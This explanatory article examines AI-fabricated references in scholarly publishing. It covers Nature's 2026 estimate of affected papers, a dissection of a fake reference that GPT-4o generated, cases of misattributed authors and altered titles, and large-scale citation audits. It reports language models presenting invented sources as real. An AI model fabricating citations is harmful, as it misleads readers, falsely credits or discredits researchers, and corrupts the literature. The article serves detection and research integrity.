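# How AI-fabricated references look real: the fake citations in Nature's 2026 analysis

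## What Nature analysed and what it found

A fabricated reference is a bibliography entry that matches no existing work. Such entries are older than artificial intelligence, but chatbots have made them far more common. Chatbots run on language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of a text and can produce authors, a title, a journal and page numbers for a work that nobody wrote. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for false content that a language model presents as fact. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that hallucinated references have also reached court filings and government reports. They are easiest to count in research papers, where a cited work either exists or does not.

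In April 2026, *Nature* published *Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature*, a feature by Naddaf and Quill. It presented an analysis that Nature had carried out with Grounded AI, a UK company that sells reference-checking software. The feature estimated that tens of thousands of 2025 publications "might include invalid references generated by AI", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). It also gave a more specific figure of more than 110,000 publications, which is based on 65 publications that Nature's journalists confirmed by hand.

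### The parts of a reference

A reference is meant to help readers find the cited work, and the details that make this possible are its metadata. The table lists the parts of a genuine reference to a letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues, who had searched biomedical papers for fabricated references. Most of the details come from the bibliography of *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), and the last one comes from the bibliography of *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026).

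| Part | In this reference | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Topaz M, Roguin N, Gupta P, Zhang Z, Peltonen L-M | Credits the people who wrote the work |
| Title | Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers | Gives the reader something to search for |
| Journal and year | The Lancet, 2026 | Places the work in a publication |
| Volume and issue | 407(10541) | Narrows the search to one issue of the journal |
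| Pages | 1779–81 | Gives the exact place in the volume |
| DOI | 10.1016/S0140-6736(26)00603-3 | Identifies the work by a code of its own |

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code registered for a publication. A web service turns the code into a link, and the DOI resolves if that link leads to an existing page. The page may be the wrong one, since a made-up DOI can match that of another article. Checking the other details takes a little longer. A reader with access to *The Lancet* can open volume 407 at page 1779 to see whether the letter is there, or can search for the title in a bibliographic database such as Crossref, OpenAlex, PubMed or Google Scholar.

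A reference is corrupted when the work is real and traceable but one or more details are wrong. If a bibliography gave the volume of the Lancet letter as 417, for example, a reader could still trace the letter by its title. If the bibliography instead listed the same five names with a title that no work has, the reference would be fabricated. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a test of three chatbots on questions about a skin disease, makes the same distinction. Its checkers called a reference inaccurate when they could identify the original publication and hallucinated when they could not.

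A blended reference combines details of several real works, for instance one paper's authors, another's journal and page numbers, and a title pieced together from a third. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, calls these "Frankenstein" citations in a passage of the Nature feature reprinted by Longreads, an article-recommendation site. A reader can usually trace a blend to a real paper if the title is real, but not if only the authors and journal are. In *The fake citation landscape*, Nick Morley, the company's head of product, describes the range from real to fake as "a blurry continuum". Nature called the references its journalists counted "invalid", and the published totals do not separate complete inventions from blends.

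### From 4,000 publications to 65

The sample consisted of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with an equal share from each month. They came from five of the largest academic publishers: Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature (which also publishes *Nature*), Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The equal monthly shares mattered because the problem was growing during the year. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of hallucinated references rose most steeply from mid-2024 and was still rising when their data ended. A sample with too many December publications would have overstated the problem for the whole year.

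Grounded AI ran the bibliographies through Veracity, its citation-checking software. Such software searches for each cited source and compares the metadata in the reference with the metadata on record. This produces a long list of mismatches, most of which are little evidence of fabrication. About one in four references in medical journals contains some error, according to systematic reviews mentioned in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Even references that look suspicious usually have an innocent explanation. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the literature on computing education, started with 464 candidates and ended with 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. Most of the others were mismatched details, valid variants or ordinary irregularities.

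The company needed a way to distinguish a chatbot's citation errors from a human author's. It used ChatGPT to generate 20,000 synthetic papers and examined their references, knowing that any errors came from the chatbot. Morley (2026) explains in *Large scale hallucinated citation problem in published literature* that the aim was to learn which citation errors are characteristic of generative AI and to classify the errors in real publications accordingly. The results informed a risk score for ranking the publications in the sample from most to least suspicious.

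The method probably favours papers whose errors resemble ChatGPT's, because its score draws on ChatGPT's errors. Fakes from another company's model may rank lower than they should. A paper written entirely by a chatbot is also unlike the usual case. Zhao and colleagues looked at how unmatched references are distributed across papers and found few papers with many of them. Most looked legitimate, with a small proportion of non-existent sources among the real ones. A paper with a single fake is harder for any scoring system to detect, and such papers seem to be common. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two fabricated references.

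Nature's journalists then searched by hand for the doubtful works cited in the 100 most suspicious-looking publications. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of them. The references turned out to be genuine in 22, and the remaining 13 cases stayed unclear.

The 22 are false positives, meaning that the software flagged genuine references as fake. They came from the top of the ranking, which held the publications the software rated most suspect. Excluding the unclear cases, the software had wrongly flagged one publication in four. If Nature had reported the software's verdict on these 100 publications without checking them by hand, its count would have been about 50% higher. Jung and colleagues advise journal editors to treat a failed automated match as a reason for manual review, not as proof of fabrication, and Nature's hand check supports this advice.

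### From 65 to 110,000

To get from the sample to the world, Nature applied the proportion of confirmed publications to a total of roughly 7 million scholarly publications in 2025:

65 ÷ 4,000 × 7,000,000 = 113,750

Nature gives the result as more than 110,000. The sample was somewhat larger than 4,000 publications, which lowers the figure slightly; a sample of 4,100 would give about 111,000. About one publication in 62 had at least one invalid reference.

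Sixty-five is a small number to base an estimate on, but the random error is tolerable. If the sample were drawn at random from all 7 million publications, the 95% confidence interval (a range that would contain the true value in 95 of 100 such draws) would run from about 89,000 to about 145,000.

The publications that nobody checked by hand matter more. Several hundred others carried some risk according to the score, but the calculation counts them all, along with the 13 unclear cases, as free of invalid references. If all 13 belonged with the 65, the estimate would rise to about 137,000. If, purely for illustration, 300 of the unchecked publications carried some risk and one in ten of these had an invalid reference, adding those 30 cases to the confirmed 65 would put the estimate at about 166,000. Nobody knows the real proportion, but it can only push the estimate up, so 65 is the minimum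 number of publications with invalid references in the sample.

Morley's estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of affected papers in 2025 is well above Nature's. Even a total of 200,000 would require about 115 affected publications in the sample, 50 more than the journalists confirmed. That is possible, since several hundred suspicious publications were not examined. However, the estimate comes from Grounded AI, which earns money from checking references, and Morley's phrase "hallucinated citation issues" could also cover corrupted references to real papers. The company's commercial interest does not affect the 65 confirmed cases in the same way, because Nature's own staff confirmed them, but it is relevant to every finding that depends on the score alone.

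Extrapolating from five publishers to all publishers adds uncertainty. Large publishers can afford more screening. Taylor & Francis, for example, told Retraction Watch that it was investing in technology and specialist staff to catch problematic citations. If smaller publishers let more fabricated references through, the worldwide rate is higher than the rate in the sample. The evidence for this is mixed, although The Slop's *tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that dont exist*, an AI-written summary of the Nature feature, calls it almost certain. Topaz said that fabricated references in the Lancet audit were disproportionately concentrated among large open-access journals and publishers. Zhao and colleagues sorted biomedical journals by scientific impact and found the highest rates in the bottom tenth and the lowest in the top tenth, with no consistent trend in between.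 Small publishers may well do worse, but Nature's sample includes none of them, so it can't show whether they do.

### How the figure compares with other counts

Other groups have counted differently and found very different rates. The Lancet audit covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. (Retraction Watch prints 4,406, with two digits swapped.) For 2025, the audit's rate was one paper in 458, or 0.22%. Nature's rate of 1.6% is more than seven times as high.

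Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of checking tools, Topaz's group counted a reference as fabricated only if its DOI or PubMed number belonged to a work with different metadata and the cited title was missing from the major databases. This test missed fakes with no identifier or with a DOI that leads nowhere. The group could verify 97.1 million of 125.6 million references. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report argued that the most blatant fakes are probably among the rest, and pointed to a paywalled materials-science article, outside the audit's range, with at least nine references that appeared to be hallucinated.

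In computer science, by contrast, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe audited 17,842 papers from three computational-linguistics conferences and found hallucinated references in 2.59% of those from 2025, compared with 0.28% the year before. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports this result and another audit, which found invalid citations in 1.07% of 56,000 published papers. The 2.59% and 1.07% rates are both within a factor of two of Nature's 1.6%, which is encouraging, but it is a weak test because the fields and periods differ.

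Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025. This is close to Nature's figure, but it counts references, while Nature's counts publications. It covers the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv, the Social Science Research Network, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Preprints are papers posted before peer review. The estimated rate in PubMed Central reached 0.27% of all references in August 2025. Topaz's group found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in papers from the same archive, or about 0.004%. Their Lancet figure is an average over three years in which the problem grew, but that explains only part of the difference. Such a wide gap between two careful audits of the same literature is a good reason to be cautious about any single total, including Nature's.

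### Whether AI produced the references

An invalid reference is evidence that somebody failed to check a source, but weaker evidence of who or what made the reference up. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) traced one non-existent work through Google Scholar and found that papers from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, had cited it. Tay suggests ordinary causes: typing errors that spread, reference lists copied without checking, and two similar papers remembered as one. Jung and colleagues add two possible causes of the recent rise in biomedicine: paper mills (businesses that produce research papers for sale) and deliberate misconduct. CIDRAP reports that Topaz's group acknowledged that changes in which journals the databases index might also have contributed.

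To account for this, Zhao and colleagues measured how many references their software failed to match before language models came into wide use. They treated that as the background level of ordinary errors and database gaps, and counted only the excess as hallucinated. Nature's sample included only publications from 2025, so it had no earlier baseline to subtract. The 20,000 synthetic papers were a partial substitute. They let Grounded AI pick out errors that look like a chatbot's, but a person who merges two papers from memory can produce a similar-looking error.

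AI is still the most likely explanation for most of the 65. The rate of unmatched references was flat until late 2022 and then climbed, and among arXiv subject areas it was higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). This evidence does not establish the origin of any particular reference in the 65, so Nature's "might" fits it better than the headlines that dropped the word.

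Nature did not publish a list of the references it confirmed as invalid, so outsiders cannot see how each fake in the 65 publications was put together. The feature mentions Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who came across a citation crediting him with a paper he had never written. It also prints one fake reference in full, but that reference came from a separate experiment, not from any of the 65 publications.

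## One fake reference, field by field

The fake reference that Nature printed is for a 2022 review article, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions". It lists the authors as Schleider, Abel and Weisz, the journal as the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, pages 351–378, and the DOI as 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012. No such article exists. OpenAI's GPT-4o made up the reference in June 2025, during an experiment described in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* by Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025).

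In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, the print version of their feature, Naddaf and Quill (2026) annotated the reference with short notes on why each part looks right. Readers can also use public records to find the real articles that the fake resembles. In some places the resemblance is closer than the notes suggest.

A single-session intervention, the supposed subject, is a mental-health programme that aims to help someone in one visit or online sitting, without assuming they will come back.

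### Authors and year

All three authors are real, and they have worked together. Jessica Schleider, a clinical psychologist at Northwestern University, specialises in single-session interventions. John Weisz supervised Schleider's doctoral dissertation at Harvard. Schleider's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists two articles by Schleider, Abel and Weisz, with the names in the same order as in the fake. The 2015 article is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, on young people's beliefs about whether personal traits can change. The 2019 article reports a trial of a single-session intervention for anxiety and depression in young people.

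A reader who searched for the three surnames and "single-session" would probably find the 2019 article and correctly conclude that these people study this subject as a team. Someone who already knows Schleider's work may not search at all, because the names look right. Expertise gives little protection against this part of the fake and may even make it more convincing.

The false part is the claim that the three wrote a review together in 2022. Schleider lists 17 peer-reviewed articles for that year. Abel co-wrote one of them, a study of brief psychotherapy among US adolescents, and Weisz co-wrote none. Schleider is unlikely to have left out a review by accident, since the list even includes a commentary that no journal published.

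The year is plausible too. In 2022 Schleider published a trial of online single-session interventions for depressed adolescents, an article on bringing such interventions into ordinary healthcare, and a co-written book chapter on their use with children and young people. An overview of the field would have fitted among these. The year also suited the prompt, which asked GPT-4o for sources preferably from the last ten years. To find the error, a reader has to check Schleider's publication list for 2022.

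### The title

Nobody has published an article with this title, but most of its words appear in a real one. In 2020 Schleider and three colleagues published "Future directions in single-session youth mental health interventions" in a journal of child and adolescent psychology. Of the main words in the fake title, only "current" and "status" are missing from the real one. Neither Abel nor Weisz was a coauthor of the 2020 article.

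The subtitle is close to a stock phrase. Schleider's earliest listed article, from 2014, has the subtitle "Present knowledge and future directions". The journal volume in question, *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* Volume 18 (2022), includes a real article titled "Psychopathy: Current Knowledge and Future Directions". A subtitle like this indicates an overview of a field, which is what the journal publishes.

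Searching for the title is the obvious check, but a search engine that finds no exact match usually offers near matches. In this case, they have the same first author and subject as the fake reference, so a hurried reader could mistake the 2020 article near the top of the results for the cited one. The reader has to compare the full titles, and then the authors, to see that it is a different work.

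### Journal, volume and pages

The *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* is a real journal with one volume a year. Volume 1 came out in 2005, so the volume number is always the year minus 2004. The fake reference correctly lists volume 18 for 2022.

The page range, 351–378, looks plausible but is wrong. In the real volume, that range covers the last seven pages of an article on recurrent depression (pages 329–357) and most of the next article, on suicide among African American adolescents (pages 359–385).

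The fake article's length, 28 pages, is typical of the journal. The contents list has 20 articles on pages 1 to 552, and they average 27 pages. All 20 start on an odd-numbered page, and so does the fake, although a randomly chosen page number would be odd half the time. None of the 20 is about single-session interventions.

To detect the problem, a reader has to check the contents list on the journal's website. Someone who knows the journal well might notice a wrong volume number, but hardly anyone knows which article is on page 351.

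### The DOI

A DOI has a prefix and a suffix, separated by a slash. The fake DOI has the same prefix as the journal's genuine DOIs, 10.1146. The suffix starts with "annurev-clinpsy", an abbreviation of the journal's name, and continues with two six-digit numbers.

Naddaf and Quill note that the fake DOI begins like others from this journal. The similarity continues well past the beginning in the DOIs of two genuine articles from volume 18, *Dissociation and Dissociative Disorders Reconsidered* (2022) and *Training the Next Generation of Clinical Psychological Scientists* by Gee, DeYoung and colleagues (2022).

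| Article | DOI |
|---|---|
| Fake reference | 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012 |
| Article on dissociation | 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102424 |
| Article on training psychologists | 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-092500 |

All three have the same first number, 081219. The fake differs from the DOI of the dissociation article only in the last three digits.

The first number may be a date, 12 August 2019 in American order, and the second a time of day. If so, the fake fits that pattern as well, since 102012 could stand for 10:20:12. This is guesswork, which the DOI Foundation advises against. *Numbering*, a chapter of its handbook, describes a DOI as a "dumb number" from which nothing should be inferred. Only the details that the publisher registered with a DOI show what it identifies. But the journal's DOIs look alike, so a reader who has seen a few will find the fake familiar.

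The DOI is still the easiest part of this reference to recognize as false. Anyone who follows the link will see within seconds that it leads to no publication. But a dead link doesn't prove that the article is fabricated, because people also mistype the DOIs of real articles.

### The review that Schleider did write

Schleider did publish a review of single-session interventions in this journal, three years after the date on the fake. *Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement* (2025), which Schleider wrote with seven colleagues, is an umbrella review, a review of existing reviews. It covers 24 systematic reviews of 415 trials.

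| Part | Fake reference | Real review |
|---|---|---|
| First author | Schleider | Schleider |
| Other authors | Abel, Weisz | Zapata, Rapoport, Wescott, Ghosh, Kaveladze, Szkody, Ahuvia |
| Year | 2022 | 2025 |
| Title | Single-session interventions for mental health | Single-session interventions for mental health problems and service engagement |
| Subtitle | Current status and future directions | Umbrella review of systematic reviews and meta-analyses |
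| Journal | Annual Review of Clinical Psychology | Annual Review of Clinical Psychology |
| Volume | 18 | 21 |
| Pages | 351–378 | None in Schleider's list |
| DOI | 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012 | 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081423-025033 |

The fake reference shares its first author, its journal and the first five words of its title with the real 2025 review, but it doesn't count as a genuine reference with errors by Linardon and colleagues' standard. They counted a reference as genuine, whatever its other errors, if a real publication closely matched both its title and its authors. The fake lists Abel and Weisz, who had no part in the review, and omits all seven of Schleider's actual co-authors.

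The likeness could mean that GPT-4o knew the real review and garbled it, but the dates do not settle this. The review was public about four months before the experiment. Northwestern University's press release, *Single session interventions significantly reduce mental health issues for youth and adults* (2025), dates from February 2025, and a New York University website posted the abstract on 5 February. There is also a preprint, *Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement*, but its record on Sciety, a website for discussing preprints, has no posting date. The preprint is unlikely to be older than 2024, because its abstract counts the same 24 systematic reviews as the published version, and the most recent of those appear to be from 2024, judging by a summary on The Mental Elf, a blog about mental-health research.

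The review could therefore have been available to GPT-4o if the model's training text included recent enough material or if it had searched the web. Linardon and colleagues used plain prompts, supplied no documents, and did not report when the training text ends. The dates allow for copying but are not evidence that it happened.

The details of the fake are some evidence that it wasn't based on the real review. Its DOI contains 081219, as the DOIs of the 2022 articles do, while the real review's contains 081423. Schleider is the only listed author who also appears on the real review, and the subtitle is different. Almost everything else could have come from older publications. The 2019 article has the same three authors in the same order, and the 2020 article has most of the title. But older publications could not have linked Schleider to this journal, because Schleider's publication list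 has no article there before 2025. That link may be a trace of the real review, or it may equally be a good guess about where a leading researcher would publish an overview.

Because the fake resembles the 2025 review, an editor who found it in a manuscript might take it for a careless reference to that review and correct the details. The reference would then lead to a real article, but that article might not support the sentence that cites it. GPT-4o's literature reviews dealt with depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. According to The Mental Elf, five of the six systematic reviews on depression in the real review found benefits from single-session interventions, compared with one of the two on eating problems. The real review could therefore support a confident claim that these interventions help with depression, but would be weak support for the same claim about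 binge eating.

### How the details support one another

Each detail of the fake is plausible given the others. Single-session interventions are the obvious subject for an article with Schleider as first author, and Abel and Weisz are natural co-authors. A 2022 article in this journal has to be in volume 18, 28 pages is a normal length for it, and the DOI looks like others from that volume. The better a reader knows the field, the better these details will seem to fit together. But no single article has these authors, this title and this place in the journal. To discover that, the reader has to check an outside record, such as the contents list of volume 18.

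## Real scientists' names and altered titles

The fake reference that Nature printed names three real psychologists who had worked together. It came from an experiment, but fake references in published papers use real names in much the same way. Some attribute a nonexistent paper to a real specialist, and others attach one team's names to another team's real paper. Language models also invent researchers, and a few of the invented names recur so often that people have learned to recognise them. Titles can be wrong too, either because a real title was altered when it was added to the bibliography or because a chatbot made up a new one from the field's usual phrases.

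### Specialists credited with papers they never wrote

An article on Springer's website cites "Momentum-space topology in materials", supposedly a 2021 paper in *Nature Communications* by "Holder, T., et al." (Momentum space describes a material by the momentum of its electrons instead of their position.) Morley found no such paper in the journal, and a Google search for the title found no close match. But a Tobias Holder has published in *Nature Communications* on related topics. A specialist would find the combination of author, subject and journal highly plausible, so Morley expects such a reference to escape notice unless somebody looks it up. The "et al." also makes the fake harder to spot, because it leaves out co-authors who might look out of place.

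False credit can also misrepresent what a person thinks. In November 2025 the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published an article criticising websites where readers comment on published papers, particularly PubPeer. Its references credited Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, with an article he never wrote, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article* (2025). A web page titled *Do you notice anything unusual or potentially problematic with this reference list?* reproduces part of what appears to be the same bibliography, including the Oransky entry, "A new kind of watchdog is shaking up research", supposedly published in *Nature* in 2019. The page lists two neighbouring entries as non-existent too: "The dark side of post-publication peer review", under the name of E. M. Bik, and a paper on the "weaponization of publishing",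 under J. A. Teixeira da Silva.

All three titles fit the citing article's subject, and the last two also fit its argument. Elisabeth Bik is one of the best-known users of PubPeer, so a reader who trusted the bibliography would conclude that she had warned against the practice she is known for.

People often learn about such references by accident, if at all. But on 31 March 2026, the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to Sarah Richardson and other scholars to tell them that they had been falsely cited, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). The headline suggests that few editors do this.

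### Real co-authors on someone else's paper

In 2017 the journal *Diabetes* published "Functional human beige adipocytes from induced pluripotent stem cells", a paper about growing a type of fat cell from stem cells. Its authors are Anne-Claire Guénantin, Nolwenn Briand, Émilie Capel and others. An article in a Taylor & Francis journal cites this paper with the right title, journal, volume and first page, but lists the authors as "Gofflot F, Chartoire N, Vasseur L, et al."

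Those three are real as well, and their names appear first on a 2007 paper in *Cell* that mapped where certain gene-regulating proteins are active in the brain. Morley points out that a reference to the *Cell* paper would list their names in exactly this form, including the "et al." The whole author list seems to have come from such a reference.

A chatbot is the likely cause, but a person could make the same mistake by copying the wrong line from a list that contained both papers. Either way, the error is hard to spot because a reader who searches for the title finds the paper and has little reason to compare the names. Software that checks only titles will accept the reference.

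This kind of error also deprives real researchers of credit. Guénantin's team did the work, but the bibliography credits somebody else. The Holder reference takes credit from no one because there is no real paper behind it. Morley warns that incorrect references can cause authors to lose citations in databases such as Web of Science and Scopus, which universities and funders use to judge researchers.

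### Invented names that models repeat

Chatbots asked to make up an expert often produce the same few names. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured how often this happens in about 20 versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The researchers, based at Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw and the University of Warsaw, used sets of 30 prompts that asked for fictional scientists, authors or research partners.

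Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, produced the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its answers to requests for a single expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced Aris Thorne in 93%. The most common name from OpenAI's models, Elara Voss, never exceeded 23%. When the prompt asked for two people, Claude Sonnet 4 paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen in 23% of answers. These percentages are rough because they come from only thirty prompts, but a rate of 93% is unlikely to be chance. The pattern was weaker in later Claude models, and Elena Vasquez appeared in at most 10% of answers from the two most recent versions tested.

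Brzozowski and Chung then searched for fake papers on Zenodo, a repository run by CERN that gives every upload a DOI. They looked for two journal titles that have no entry in Crossref and found 1,655 records they judged to be fake. The records give publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but the DOI registry shows that 99% of them date from March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez is listed as an author on 77 of the records, more than anyone else, although the search had not used that name.

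These 1,655 records are fake papers, not fake references. Semantic Scholar, a large search engine for research, listed none of them as of May 2026. They matter here because, if somebody cited one, the DOI would resolve and the title and authors on the page would match the reference, so a reader could identify the fake only by its journal.

The names themselves would be weak evidence. Elena Vasquez appears on fewer than 5% of the records, and the other frequent authors, such as Liam Chen with 74, were not among the names the models produced most often in the tests. Real people are also called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. A well-known invented name is only a reason to look up the author.

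It is also unclear how often these names appear in bibliographies. The prompts asked for fictional people, whereas someone who wants references asks for work by real people. The fake references described so far all name real researchers. But the invented names do appear where scholars look for papers. One paper on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, lists as co-authors Aris Thorne, a name Google's model often produces, and Elena Vasquez, a name Anthropic's model often produces.

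### Titles made of stock phrases

"Momentum-space topology in materials" names a subject but no finding. The same is true of two other cited titles on Morley's list of sources that do not appear to exist: "Corporate social responsibility and sustainable reputation management" and "Hearing loss in patients with chronic kidney disease: a review of current literature". The title of the fake Schleider review is similar.

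A title like this is hard to doubt because it makes no claim that might surprise an expert. Many genuine titles are just as bland, so blandness doesn't help to tell fake titles from real ones. For journal articles, Morley recommends opening the volume and issue given in the reference. Even this check can mislead if the journal is hard to access or the title is a translation.

An altered title is easier to trace because the original is usually still recognisable. A subtitle may be missing, or synonyms may replace some words. Such a reference is a corrupted citation of a real work, but the more the title changes, the harder that work is to identify.

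### The Cabanac case

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, studies fabricated papers. In 2021 he and two colleagues posted a preprint about "tortured phrases", odd wordings that appear in scientific papers in place of established terms. No journal published the preprint.

Early in 2026, Google Scholar alerted Cabanac to a new citation in the *International Dental Journal*. The citing paper, *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* by Duane, Ashley and Larkin (2026), tests whether ChatGPT can estimate a dental practice's carbon emissions. Cabanac did not recognise the reference, and told Naddaf and Quill that this was very surprising.

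| Part | Real preprint | Reference in the dental paper |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Cabanac, Labbé, Magazinov | The same |
| Year | 2021 | 2021 |
| Title | Tortured phrases: A dubious writing style emerging in science (followed by a second part about problems at established journals) | Tortured phrases: a dubious writing style emerging in science |
| Published in | arXiv, a preprint server | *Nature* |
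| DOI | Leads to the preprint | Does not lead to the preprint |

Naddaf and Quill write that the citation's title resembled the preprint's. In the published bibliography, it is the preprint's title without the second half, which a human author might also have cut. The wrong journal is the more serious error because it presents an unpublished preprint as an article in one of the world's most prestigious journals.

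Duane and colleagues warn that tools like ChatGPT can fabricate sources. Two sentences later, they cite Cabanac for the claim that ChatGPT may overlook less-cited datasets or leave out whole categories of environmental information. A preprint about strange wording in journals is an unlikely source for that claim.

Cabanac reported the reference on PubPeer in January, and in March the journal corrected it to cite the preprint. Brett Duane, a public-health researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used ChatGPT to help find potentially relevant references and had checked all of them independently. Duane described this one as "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion", added by accident during drafting, and said it did not affect the paper's conclusions.

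The explanation fits the evidence, since the authors, the year and half the title are right. It also means the team's checks missed at least one reference, even though the paper's authors knew about the problem and had written about it. The correction fixes the link between the reference and the preprint, but if the sentence citing it wasn't changed, readers will now find a real work that probably doesn't support that sentence.

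Cabanac is stricter than the journal was. Cabanac told Naddaf and Quill that a paper with hallucinated citations is "like a plane flying with inexistent bolts", and thinks publishers should promptly attach a public warning to such a paper, then decide whether to correct or retract it.

### Four computing conferences before and after ChatGPT

Single cases show what can go wrong but not how often. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked every paper from the 2021 and 2025 editions of four high-performance computing conferences, before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

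Their software extracted each bibliography and searched six sources, including Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. It accepted a reference only if the details matched exactly. That left around five to ten references per paper for the researchers to check by hand. They ignored typing errors, missing subtitles and other small slips, and sorted what remained into two groups:

- **Rephrased titles.** The wording differs but the meaning is the same, and a similar paper by the listed authors exists in the place cited.
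- **Fully mysterious citations.** The place cited does not exist or contains an unrelated paper by other people, and Google searches turn up nothing similar.

The 2021 proceedings contained neither kind. In 2025, both kinds appeared at all four conferences, with 38 such references in 13 of 353 papers. The share of affected papers ranged from under 2% to nearly 6% by conference. If the 2021 proceedings were of similar size, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the difference.

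The 13 papers are a better measure than the 38 references. In one paper, more than half of the references were rephrased or fully mysterious. If that paper had 30 references, the low end of the usual range according to Bienz and colleagues, it would account for at least 16 of the 38. Most of the other papers had one or a few such references.

The researchers also looked for references in which more than half of the listed authors were wrong. They again found none in 2021, but found 46 in 2025, in 15 papers. The 46 include every fully mysterious citation among the 38, but not the rephrased titles, which by definition have the right authors. Each of the four conferences had at least one rephrased title, so at most 34 of the 38 were fully mysterious. At least 12 of the 46 must therefore be references to real papers with mostly wrong authors, like the one that credits Gofflot.

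The counts are probably somewhat low, because Bienz and colleagues included a reference only if they could search the journal or proceedings it named, and they excluded references to websites. They chose conferences they knew as authors or organisers, so the rates may not hold for other fields.

They could not prove that AI produced any of the references. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of generative AI, and none disclosed using it for citations. But one paper included a genuine reference whose web address had a tag showing that the link came from ChatGPT, and its authors had acknowledged using AI only to correct grammar. A missing disclosure is therefore weak evidence that authors did not use AI for citations.

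One completely mysterious citation turned out to match the exact title of an unfinished paper on ResearchGate, which had empty figures and bulleted lists instead of paragraphs. Somebody had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline. The timing suggests the upload was meant to back up the reference, though it could be a coincidence. Another 40 similar papers have since appeared on the same profile.

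### How Zhao and colleagues searched 111 million references

Zhao and colleagues worked on a far larger scale, collecting 111 million references from 2.5 million papers posted or published between January 2020 and August 2025. For PubMed Central, one of their four sources, they used a random tenth of the papers to save computing time.

The audit depends on titles. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describe the procedure:

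1. They set aside the 18.2% of references that had no title.
2. They searched for each remaining title in the combined records of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Small differences in wording did not matter, and neither did a missing subtitle. This step matched 95.1% of the references.
3. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove news articles, reports and other non-academic sources and to repair titles that the software had read incorrectly. After another search, 1.54% were still unmatched.
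4. They looked for these in Google Scholar. A title with no paper behind it passed only if at least three other records cited or mentioned it, because Google Scholar sometimes lists papers that don't exist.

Many references that failed all these steps were still genuine. Some were in languages that the databases cover poorly, and others had formatting problems. The researchers therefore counted only the excess over the level before chatbots, using November 2022 as the baseline month and adjusting for differences between the journals and other venues cited.

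For August 2025, this came to 12,738 hallucinated references: 8,140 in PubMed Central, 3,353 in arXiv, 767 in the Social Science Research Network and 478 in bioRxiv. The PubMed Central figure, almost two thirds of the total, was scaled up from the random tenth.

The estimate of 146,932 for 2025 is partly a forecast. The data stop in August, so the researchers fitted an exponential curve and extended it to December. Even if the monthly number had stayed at its August level, the last four months would have added about 51,000, more than a third of the total. If growth slowed in the autumn, the true figure is lower.

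Eight students checked the method by searching the internet, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. The share they judged non-existent agreed with the statistical estimate, within the margin of error, in all four collections.

The audit would accept the Gofflot reference because its title is real, and the Cabanac reference because a title that matches the first part of a longer one counts as a match. The estimate therefore covers little besides made-up titles, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues regard it as a lower bound.

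### Who receives the false credit

Zhao and colleagues also examined whose names appear on the references that match no real title. They used only arXiv papers, and only references that give authors' first names in full, because initials are too ambiguous to link to a person. The references that name Holder, Gofflot, Schleider and Cabanac all use initials, so none would have qualified.

They looked up each name in Semantic Scholar and, because many researchers share a name, kept only papers whose titles and abstracts were close in content to the paper containing the reference. They counted a name as a real author if it had at least one such paper. For comparison, they took ordinary references from papers of the same month and subfield that had equally long bibliographies and no unmatched references. They weighted each unmatched reference by the estimated probability that it was hallucinated,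 since some are ordinary errors.

Names on hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match a real author than those on other references. Chatbots probably invented many of the unmatched names. But a real researcher from a distant field would also fail to match, so the figure does not show how many names were invented.

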